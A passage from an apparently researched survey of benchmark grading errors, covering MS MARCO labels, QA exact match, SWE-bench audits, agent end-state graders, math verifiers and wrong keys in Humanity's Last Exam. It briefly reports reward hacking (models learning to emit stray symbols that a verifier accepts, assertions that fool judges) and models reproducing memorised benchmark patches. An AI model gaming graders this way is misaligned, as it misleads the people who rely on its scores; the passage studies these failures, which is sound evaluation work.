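| B | 4 | 0.395 | 0.564 |
| C | 5 | 0.388 | 0.583 |
| D | 9 | 0.386 | 0.504 |
| F | 11 | 0.370 | 0.570 |
| H | 13 | 0.361 | 0.562 |
| K | 81 | 0.298 | 0.366 |
| L | 86 | 0.278 | 0.467 |

Run A led the available runs on the old labels but fell behind B, C, F and H on the new ones. Across all 16 runs the researchers scored, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.65. Run C, the new leader, used a ranker trained to compare passages with one another, while most competing runs scored each passage separately. Arabzadeh and colleagues hoped the field had not missed a promising direction here. Buckley and colleagues had the same worry about concept matching.

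The score of 0.332 means that the label stayed the same for roughly a third of the queries. It probably understates the quality of the old labels. Workers judged each pair only once, so some good labels must have lost by mistake. A list of only old labels also earns nothing when the label changes, while a real run gets partial credit for placing the new label second or third. Comparing top passages directly avoids that second problem and gives milder results. Three runs beat the old labels by a statistically significant margin, winning around 60% of the comparisons, but run A won only 49%.

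The new labels also came partly from the runs they were used to score. Every run in the pool gained at least 0.10 under the new labels, and no run outside it gained more than about 0.07. The runs outside it were weaker systems, which may explain some of the difference, but pooling bias would also produce this pattern. The researchers checked run L, which gained far more than its neighbour K. They removed the passages L had contributed, rebuilt the labels, and found that L still improved relative to similar runs. They didn't report the same check for the other pooled runs, couldn't obtain the RocketQA run, and tested only the passage leaderboard.

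### Why a better system can score lower

Reciprocal rank falls whenever another passage moves above the labelled one, whether that passage is better or worse. Suppose a query has a labelled passage L, a better but unlabelled passage P, and an irrelevant passage X. A weak system returns X, L, P and scores 0.5. An improved system returns L, X, P and scores 1. A system that ranks all three correctly returns P, L, X and scores 0.5 again.

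When a benchmark is new, most passages ranked above the labelled one are poor answers, so better systems rank them lower and scores rise. Once systems start to find passages like P, further improvement moves the labelled passage down the ranking and lowers the score. Both effects happen at the same time on different queries, so the average score can rise, stall or fall.

The labels also limit the score of a system that orders every passage correctly. If the labelled passage is the best one for a share b of the queries, such a system scores at most b + (1 − b)/2, because the labelled passage can be no higher than second on the rest. With b at one third, the limit is 0.67. A system can exceed it only by learning which passages the assessors happened to mark. The best leaderboard score in early 2021 was 0.439, which is below this limit, and Arabzadeh and colleagues say only that improvement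 may already have been lowering scores.

Some systems do seem to have learned the assessors' habits. Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, collected over 10,000 preference judgments on 50 questions for 63 runs from a 2021 TREC track that used MS MARCO passages. The run that came first on the MS MARCO labels landed just below the median on the preferences. Its builders were known for their experience with MS MARCO. Yan and colleagues then made substitute labels by picking, for each question, a random passage from those with the highest relevance grade. The best MRR on these was between 0.12 and 0.22, against 0.37 on the real labels. Systems were therefore much better at finding the MS MARCO label than at finding an equally relevant passage. (Part of the reason may be that the labels came from one search engine's top ten, so they were easy to retrieve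 in the first place.)

### Evidence that the order holds

Mackenzie and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion the same year. For each query, they searched with the labelled passage as the search text and counted the top results, up to 20, as relevant too. When they rescored 75 runs on the development set this way, scores rose a great deal, but the order of the top systems hardly changed. A version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the leading systems stayed above 0.9.

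The two results are compatible because the experiments changed the labels in different ways. Mackenzie and colleagues kept every old label and added passages that resembled it, so a system good at finding the labelled passage would also be good at finding the added ones. Their result shows that leaving equivalent passages unlabelled does little harm to the ranking. Arabzadeh and colleagues replaced the label with a passage people preferred, which might not resemble it at all. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022), who ran the leaderboard, report in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* that its rankings were also stable under bootstrapping, in which researchers resample the queries many times and rank the systems again each time. But resampling queries can't reveal a quirk shared by all the labels.

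Adding more labels per query delays the problem but doesn't remove it. TREC's 2019 deep learning track had assessors judge pooled passages for 43 MS MARCO queries. *Rank1* (2025) tested new rerankers on these queries that reason about a passage before scoring it. The largest had an nDCG@10 of 66.0, compared with 77.2 for an older reranker. The Rank1 team then judged every top-ten passage that had no judgment or that counted as an error for any of the models. The new reranker rose to 80.1, and the older one fell to 76.9. The 11-point deficit had disappeared, though the exact lead is doubtful because the team was judging its own system and Rank1 had the most passages that could gain from new judgments.

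Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had eight retrieval researchers rejudge passages for the same 43 queries. The order of systems stayed mostly the same under the new judgments, with a tau of about 0.9. They also ranked passages by the researchers' grades and scored these rankings against the original judgments, as they would a search system's. The best of these rankings scored 0.81, and the best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would probably be matching the original assessors' opinions more closely than other competent people do.

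### Keeping the best known answer up to date

Arabzadeh and colleagues don't want to go back to deep pools. They accept the idea of a single label but think it should be the best known answer, which organisers keep current:

1. When a new run puts an unlabelled passage first for a query, show people that passage next to the current label.
2. If they prefer the new passage, make it the label.
3. Rescore the old runs with the new labels.

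The third step is implicit in their proposal, since scores on different labels aren't comparable. This takes little work because a new run adds at most one comparison per query. Another advantage, according to Yan and colleagues, is that an unjudged passage distorts this kind of score only if it is better than everything found so far, whereas in an ordinary collection it only has to be relevant.

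The difficulty is that human judgments are noisy. If people choose wrongly a third of the time and the organisers ask only one person, the best passage has about a one in eight chance of being preferred to five inferior challengers in a row. Errors are most likely when the passages are close in quality. Yan and colleagues collected a second round of judgments on their finalists, and the two rounds agreed on a best passage for only 22 of the 50 questions. Combining the two rounds reduced the number of ties. Choosing wrongly between two nearly equal passages does searchers little harm, but it still changes the scores of the systems that return them. It would be safer to replace the label only when several people prefer the challenger, and to keep both passages when the vote is close.

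Microsoft retired the passage leaderboard on 1 January 2023.

### Answer lists in question answering

Researchers had met a related problem when testing *open-domain question answering*, where a system answers a factual question without being given a source text. They compare the system's answer with a short list of accepted ones, usually by *exact match*, which requires the answer to be identical to a listed one apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. A correct answer that isn't on the list is therefore marked wrong.

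Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, had three people rate each answer from eight systems. The answer lists came from five annotators per question but still left out correct answers. When only answers that raters called definitely correct were counted, accuracy rose by between 18% and 32% of its original value. The ranking reversed in two close contests. In one, a system that had trailed by 33.4 to 32.1 led by 42.2 to 39.4 after the ratings. The system it overtook looked up a similar question in a store of question-answer pairs and returned the stored answer, which may have kept its wording close to the lists.

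Language models lost far more than these earlier systems did. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) judged 12 systems' answers to 301 questions without knowing which system wrote each answer. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for observed scores, assuming no false acceptances. This assumption is reasonable here because *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that this kind of matching rarely accepts an answer that people reject.

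| System | Exact match | Human judgment | Implied false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 0.82 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 0.55 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 0.31 |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 0.27 |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 0.22 |

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, gained 59 points without examples and 42 with them. The other ten systems, which all answered from retrieved passages, gained between 13 and 22. With examples, InstructGPT went from eleventh place to first. With only 301 questions, its lead of under three points could be chance, but its move into the leading group is too large for that.

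Half of the 493 correct answers that exact match rejected meant the same as a listed answer, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the list had "1995". Showing InstructGPT 64 sample questions with short answers taught it the expected format, which probably explains why exact match then rejected fewer of its correct answers. Other rejected answers were correct but missing from the list. Asked for an earlier name of Beijing, a system answered "Jicheng", but the list had "Peking". About a fifth of the rejections came from questions with many possible answers, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly.

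Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions from TREC 2002, whose reference answers are patterns that allow for variations in wording. Systems scored an average of 10 points lower with the patterns than with human judges, compared with 24 points lower on the first set, though the systems and questions were not all the same. Both methods ranked the older neural systems in the same order, but InstructGPT overtook the best system from 2002 only when people judged the answers.

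## Coding and agent benchmarks that reject working solutions

Checking whether a grader has wrongly rejected a computer program takes longer than checking a fact, such as whether Jicheng is an old name for Beijing, because someone has to understand the program, the fault it was supposed to repair and the tests it failed. OpenAI has had teams of engineers check two widely used coding benchmarks for this problem, and in both they found many tasks whose tests can reject working code.

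### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Both benchmarks follow the design of SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task begins with an *issue*, a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. A programmer later resolved the issue with a *pull request*, a set of changes containing both new code and new tests. The new code is the *gold patch*, and the benchmark uses the tests as its reference. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure:

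1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests, the gold patch or the discussion of the pull request.
2. The model edits the code.
3. The grader runs the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place.
4. The grader runs the PASS_TO_PASS tests, which pass both before and after the gold patch. These are regression tests, and they show whether the edit has broken something else.
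5. The edit succeeds only if every test in both sets passes.

The grader runs tests on the model's code rather than comparing it with the gold patch, so in principle any working fix can pass. But whoever wrote the tests knew what the particular change they were checking looked like. If even one test depends on a detail of that change, a working fix without that detail fails.

In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library reported in an issue that a function accepted an argument called `copy` but ignored it. The issue doesn't say what should happen instead. The project's developers decided to phase the argument out and warn anyone who used it, and the hidden test checks for the exact wording of their warning. They chose that wording in the pull request discussion, so a model would have to guess three sentence fragments word for word.

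In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540, and used 500 of these to make SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of that rise came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

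### Tests that ask for more than the task does

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wasn't clear whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they reported.

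| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check functions the task doesn't describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. The task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. The issue is a request for the diagrams to include type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. In the pull request, some of the new code is in a function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports, but that name does not appear in the issue. If a model writes the same logic under another name, the import fails before any of the tests in the file run, and the grader rejects the fix without checking the diagrams.

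The tests for sympy-18199 check behavior that the task doesn't describe. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. When p divides a exactly, x = 0 is always a solution, but the issue reports that the function doesn't return it, for example when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. A short check for this case would fix the problem. The original pull request also resolved two other issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task describes only the missing zero. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

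A patch that returns the missing root is correct, because the benchmark gives the model only that issue to resolve. The failing grade is therefore a false rejection, even though an engineer on the SymPy project might have known about the other issues and fixed them together.

These tasks had all passed the 2024 screening, in which an objection from any one of three reviewers was enough to discard a task. Those reviewers weren't necessarily familiar with the projects, and a test that imports `get_annotation` looks reasonable beside a gold patch that defines it. The problem is easier to notice after a model has written a good fix and failed the test.

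### From flawed tasks to rejected patches

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If no system could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6% (418 out of 500). The best system, at 80.9%, would have had fewer than 14 tasks left to gain, and that limit alone would explain the slowdown.

That ceiling is only a rough guide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. If all of them are among the 82, only 51 remain out of reach and the ceiling rises to 89.8%. The ceiling could also be too high, because the engineers examined only tasks that gave o3 trouble. The tests for the other 362 evidently accept o3's fixes, but some may reject solutions that take a different approach. Choosing tasks by one model's failures leaves the same kind of blind spot as building a pool from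 similar runs.

The share of flawed tasks is also different from the false rejection rate. Suppose 30 tasks in a benchmark of 100 have narrow tests, and a system writes correct patches for 80 tasks, including 24 of those 30. The result depends on how often its patches happen to fit the tests:

| Correct patches rejected on the 24 flawed tasks | False rejection rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 78% |
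| 12 | 15% | 68% |
| 24 | 30% | 56% |

All three rows have the same tests and the same true ability. A system that names and arranges code as the project's maintainers do may end up in the top row, while an equally capable system that does so differently may end up in the bottom one. OpenAI states in its summary that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct submissions. Even if all of those problems do have such tests, the figure doesn't show how many correct submissions were rejected.

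### When a model remembers the gold patch

A patch can fit the tests because the original fix was in the model's training data. SWE-bench's projects, issues and patches are all public. One task from Django, a framework for building websites, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, though the issue doesn't explicitly ask for it. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the parameter had perhaps been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to implement it. That information comes from Django's release notes. An engineer who had only the issue would have had little reason to choose that name.

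The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen by 6.0 points in six months. The two figures don't measure the same thing, and some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, since OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one. But memory of this sort could raise a score as much as half a year of reported progress did.

OpenAI looked for more cases of models recalling benchmark tasks by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the condition added by the gold patch after seeing only part of one sentence from the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled both a task's description and its patch from the task ID alone. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such recall is.

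Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, give rates for four more recent models. They revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue piece by piece, from general to specific, without showing the project's code. Human experts then judged whether the model had produced details it hadn't been told. Every model did so for more than 65% of the tasks. This figure includes cases where a model named the right file or function, which it might work out from general knowledge of Django. For more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests, which is much harder to explain by inference.

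Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming the projects' own classes and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), changing the order of definitions and rewriting the code near the bug without fixing it. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. To check whether the disguise simply made the projects harder to work on, they repeated the test on tasks created after the models' release. The agents took more steps on these tasks, but their pass rates stayed about the same. Familiarity with the original code therefore seems to account for most of the fall.

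Researchers usually worry that memorisation gives a model passes it hasn't earned. When tests are narrow, it also puts models that haven't memorised anything at a disadvantage. A model that recalls `get_annotation` passes pylint-4551, while one that solves the problem independently will probably fail. Memorisation therefore lowers a model's false rejection rate (f in the earlier formula) on the tasks where other models' rates are highest. A retrieval system gains a similar advantage from having contributed to the pool. OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed.

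### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a training data company, built SWE-bench Pro with longer and more varied tasks. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. Each task adds a list of requirements to the issue, including details of how the gold patch works, so that a model doesn't have to guess names as it does in pylint-4551.

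The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Many tests hardly checked the requested function. One task asked for users to be able to register without an email address, but its tests supplied an email address every time. In another task, from a project called flipt, the tests required the wrong behaviour. The developers had mistakenly made an operator meaning "is not one of" identical to "is one of". Since 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, the operator should return true, but the tests expected false, so a correct implementation would fail. The developers later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix.

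OpenAI carried out its own audit later in 2026, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could run the tests and read the surrounding code, because a requirement missing from the prompt may still be plain from the project's conventions. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any broken tasks it missed.

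OpenAI uses "broken" for four faults, and a task with one of them may still be possible to pass. The first is overly strict tests, which OpenAI had earlier called narrow. The second is underspecified prompts, its new name for the problem of wide tests, which check for behaviour the prompt doesn't describe. The third is misleading prompts, which point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject. The fourth is low-coverage tests, which by contrast check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

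The scores confirm that many broken tasks can be passed. When Scale Labs first reported results, the best was GPT-5's 23.3%. Eight months later the best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks, which left 144 failures. Even if every one of those failures was on a task that the agent review called broken, the model must have passed the other 56. The same subtraction works for the engineers' count:

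| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks called broken | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly because the tests are too lax | about 30 | about 69 |
| Mainly for another reason | about 170 | about 180 |
| Broken tasks the best model passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Those broken mainly for another reason, at least | 26 | 36 |

If every broken task were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the lower count, but the best model had already scored almost eight points more. Lax tests explain only part of this, because the model also passed at least 26 tasks with some other main fault, presumably by guessing what the tests required, inferring it from the project or remembering it. In its February tests, OpenAI had found much less memorisation of SWE-bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. But a model may need to remember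 only one name to pass a strict test.

The two reviews also agree more closely than their totals suggest. The totals differ by 49 tasks, but about 39 of those come from the engineers being more willing to call tests too lax. The reviews differ by only about ten tasks on faults that could cause correct work to be rejected. A commenter on the *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* post audited the whole set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The best model failed only 19.7% of the tasks, so the upper end of that range must be too high, unless "unsolvable" includes tasks that a model can pass from memory.

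### Datacurve's audit

In May 2026, Datacurve released an audit of SWE-bench Pro that looked at individual submissions. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each of them three times. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem. By its verdicts, the benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. (Datacurve's own summary gives 25% and 8%.)

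Datacurve has a commercial interest in this result. It sells coding data, training environments and benchmarks to AI developers (AI Engineer, *Datacurve*), and Brandom (2025), in *Datacurve raises $15 million to take on Scale AI*, presents it as a challenger to the company behind SWE-bench Pro. Employees of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in that funding round. Datacurve also used the audit to introduce its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. The comparison is plausible, since Epoch AI says DeepSWE has hand-written tests of observable behaviour, but Datacurve chose the method by which its own benchmark did better.

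The 24% rate can't apply to every model, because a perfect system would then score only 76%, and the best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. For the system with that score, f was at most about 20%. Either the strongest model lost fewer correct patches than the ones Datacurve tested, or the tests for the 30 tasks were stricter than average, or the judge accepted some incorrect patches. The second explanation could matter because the sample is small and all 30 attempts at a task face the same tests, so a few very strict tests could account for much of the total.

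### Agents judged by their end state

Some benchmarks check the output of the model's work instead of using tests. BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, show how this can fail with a question about the country with the smallest population. One query returns every country that shares the minimum, and another sorts the countries by population and returns the first. Both are reasonable, but if two countries tie, their results differ and only one can match the reference.

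Benchmarks for agents that operate websites or handle customers' requests make a similar comparison. The grader checks the *end state*, the condition of the web page or database after the agent has finished, against a reference. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the reference include every end state a successful agent could reach, to avoid false rejections. They assessed ten agent benchmarks against a checklist of such rules and found grading faults in seven.

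OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer. Many graders for its Chrome tasks find the relevant part of a live web page by its class name or its position in the page's code. These graders can go out of date when a website changes, and by the time of the assessment 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked. In some of them, a correct solution could fail because the grader searched for a page element that no longer existed. In others, the website no longer had the function that the task needed, so no correct solution was possible.

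Zhu and colleagues report that these faults lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 points. But 28% is also the share of tasks that were flawed (13 of 46). The score could drop that much only if UI-TARS would otherwise have succeeded on all 13, so it is safer to read the figure as an upper limit. Here too, the share of flawed tasks is easy to confuse with the share of correct work rejected.

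τ-bench puts agents in the role of customer-service staff for an airline or a shop. Its grader compares the company's database after the conversation with a reference database and, for some tasks, looks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies. Zhu and colleagues accepted that only one final database state can follow from a successful conversation. The booking that Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded and then changed, in the later τ2-bench, is a reason to doubt that this always holds.

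Comparing end states can penalise a resourceful agent, and it can also reward one that does nothing. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, which gave it a higher score than an agent built on GPT-4o.

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, can also reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. It grades some answers by exact match, which rejects a correct answer that is worded differently, though some of those failures are the agent's fault because WebArena prescribes a format. It grades other answers with a language model, which accepted "45 minutes plus 8", or 53 minutes, for a question whose reference answer was 63 minutes.

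Of the six main findings that Zhu and colleagues list, five concern scores that are too high, and only OSWorld's concerns a score that is too low. False rejections may be more common than this count suggests, because they are harder to find. Researchers can expose a lax grader in minutes by writing an agent that does nothing or prints the whole database. To expose an overly strict grader, they need a correct solution that its builders didn't think of, and there is no equally quick way to produce one.

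### Scores in safety decisions

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that AI developers use leaderboard scores to promote models and companies use them to choose tools. He argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements that its tests assume, its checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. With the list of hidden requirements, a buyer could tell whether a model failed to fix a bug or failed to guess a name that the tests expected.

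Safety researchers also rely on these benchmark scores. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, added SWE-bench Pro to its public dashboard partly to ground discussions of AI safety, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, OpenAI has used SWE-bench as one of several measures of how far a model can act on its own. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety and distort research priorities.

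A uniform false rejection rate does little harm to a comparison between two models, but it matters for a safety threshold, which depends on the absolute score. If a developer in 2024 had decided to add safeguards once a model could resolve 30% of such tasks, GPT-4o would have been far below that threshold on the original SWE-bench, at 16%, and above it on SWE-bench Verified, at 33.2%.

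## Reasoning benchmarks that match answers or proofs to a reference

Graders often make mistakes on mathematics and physics questions with one final answer, even though deciding whether two expressions mean the same thing looks easier than grading a code change. Sometimes the reference answer is wrong too. Proofs are even harder to grade, because the grader has to judge the whole argument.

### From a written solution to a verdict

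Automatic answer matching has three steps:

1. *Extract* the final answer from the model's response. The prompt usually asks for it in a box or on the last line, and a program looks there.
2. *Normalise* it by removing spaces, units and formatting commands, and by converting variants such as 1/2 and 0.5 to one form.
3. *Compare* it with the reference, either by fixed rules or by asking a language model.

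Each step can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Suppose a question asks where x² − 7x + 10 is negative, and the reference is the interval (2, 5). A model correctly answers 2 < x < 5, but doesn't box the answer and ends by checking that the value at x = 3 is −2. An extractor that falls back on the last number in the response takes −2 as the answer. A normalising rule that deletes commas, so that 1,000 matches 1000, turns the reference (2, 5) into (25). Even if extraction and normalisation preserve both answers, a plain text comparison fails because one is an interval and the other an inequality.

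Suppose the reference is (x − 1)(x + 3) and the model writes x² + 2x − 3. Comparing the text fails again, but an algebra program can subtract one expression from the other, expand the result and get zero. That test is right for most questions, but it wrongly accepts the model's answer if the task was to factorise x² + 2x − 3, because the model has only repeated the expression it was given. A verifier given only the two answers can't tell whether the question asked for a factorisation.

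Benchmark builders can prevent some of these errors by controlling the form of the answer. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer as a number or a symbolic expression, so the grader doesn't have to search through prose (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues replaced formula answers with numerical ones. One contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, convert to photons in a solid. The benchmark version adds values for the coupling strength, the refractive index and the axion's velocity, and requires the rate at two axion masses. Correct formulas then give the same two numbers even if they are written differently. They chose this method over a language model as judge because a judge would have been another source of error. The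 method doesn't help when a problem leaves a convention unstated, so they still had to widen the grading key for two problems.

### How much rule-based verifiers miss

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often verifiers reject correct answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two responses to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels, including some from a fifth dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

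The study reports *recall*, the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts, which is one minus the false rejection rate. These are the figures for three widely used rule-based verifiers on responses from one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

| Dataset | VERL | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepscaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
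| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The VERL verifier mostly compares text, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. Huang and colleagues give an average recall of 86%, which matches VERL's average over the four mathematics datasets. The other two average 92% and 93%, so the 86% figure understates their recall. But all three do badly on WebInstruct-Verified, where even the best rejects 42% of correct answers. This dataset includes subjects such as physics and finance, and its answers are less uniform.

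Some of the rejected answers were ordinary. In one case, the reference for an angle was π/4 and the model answered 45°. In another, the reference was Cₙ⁴, the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

The verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer. Their *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.98 on every dataset. Rules of this kind therefore err mainly by rejecting correct answers.

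Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions only strong models can solve tend to have complicated answers, which are harder to match. If so, the false rejection rate rises with model ability, which makes the gap between the scores of strong and weak models smaller than it should be.

All these figures leave out correct responses that were rejected because the reference was wrong. GPT-4o was instructed to compare each response with the reference, without solving the question, so these rejections counted as proper. The actual false rejection rates are therefore higher.

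### Language models as verifiers

A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a rule for it. Huang and colleagues tested this on responses that the Hugging Face verifier had rejected. General-verifier, a small model trained for the task, did best, accepting 86% of the correct answers among them. They then built a hybrid that applies the rules first and uses the model to check only the answers the rules reject. On Skywork-OR1, this raised recall from 0.88 to 0.98, which means the false rejection rate fell from about 12% to 2%. Precision fell from 0.99 to 0.98.

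The problem is worse if somebody tries to fool the verifier. One test paired 471 questions with 13 kinds of non-answer, including stray symbols, gibberish and openings that assert the answer is correct. General-verifier accepted 22% of these openings. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a general mathematics model acting as judge, accepted 44% of the stray symbols. Larger models were only sometimes more reliable. A mathematics model with 72 billion parameters still accepted 19% of the stray symbols, while a general model of the same size accepted 0.4%.

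The safest verifier was xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives its verdict directly instead of reasoning first. It accepted about 1% or less of each of the six main kinds of non-answer. Huang and colleagues think an attacker can steer a verifier's written reasoning. That is plausible, but all the direct-answering verifiers they tested came from the xVerify family, so its training could also be the reason. xVerify-3B-Ia also recovered fewer of the wrongly rejected answers than general-verifier did (78% against 86%). A model is unlikely to answer with a lone bracket in an ordinary benchmark run, though models did learn to do so when a verifier supplied their reward in training.

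These verifiers are small, and graders can now use much stronger models. The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues gives an idea of what remains after that change. Besides the PHYBench failures described earlier, its reviewers examined GPT-5.6-Sol's failures on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Grading method | Questions audited | Grader at fault | Question or reference at fault | Model at fault |
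|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | rules | 56 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | rules | 74 | 48 | 26 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | rules and a language model | 22 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | language model | 98 | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Graders that included a language model caused 7 of 120 failures, while graders that used only rules caused 88 of 130. The grading method can't explain the whole difference, because the benchmarks contain different kinds of questions. Most of the remaining failures came from defective questions and from wrong references, which a better verifier would not fix because it would still reject correct answers that disagree with the reference, and do so more reliably.

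### Wrong keys in Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam with nearly 1,000 specialists, who contributed its 2,500 questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the selection process. Contributors first put each question to several leading models, and human reviewers saw it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which two rounds of review reduced to the final set.

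This filter makes wrong keys more common among the questions that remain, because it removes a question when a model's answer matches the key, and a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 submissions, or 2,100 questions, had wrong keys. If all of them passed the filter, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that remained. This calculation treats every submission as a separate question, which probably overstates the effect. As models improve, fewer sound questions pass the filter, and the share with wrong keys rises.

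Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, so they could easily miss wrong answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on a check by FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature. Using AI analysis and human review, FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published work. Scale AI later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

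Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Subject experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several models attempted each question as a cross-check. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. The revised questions include some where only the worked solution needed repair, so not all 1,143 had wrong answer keys.

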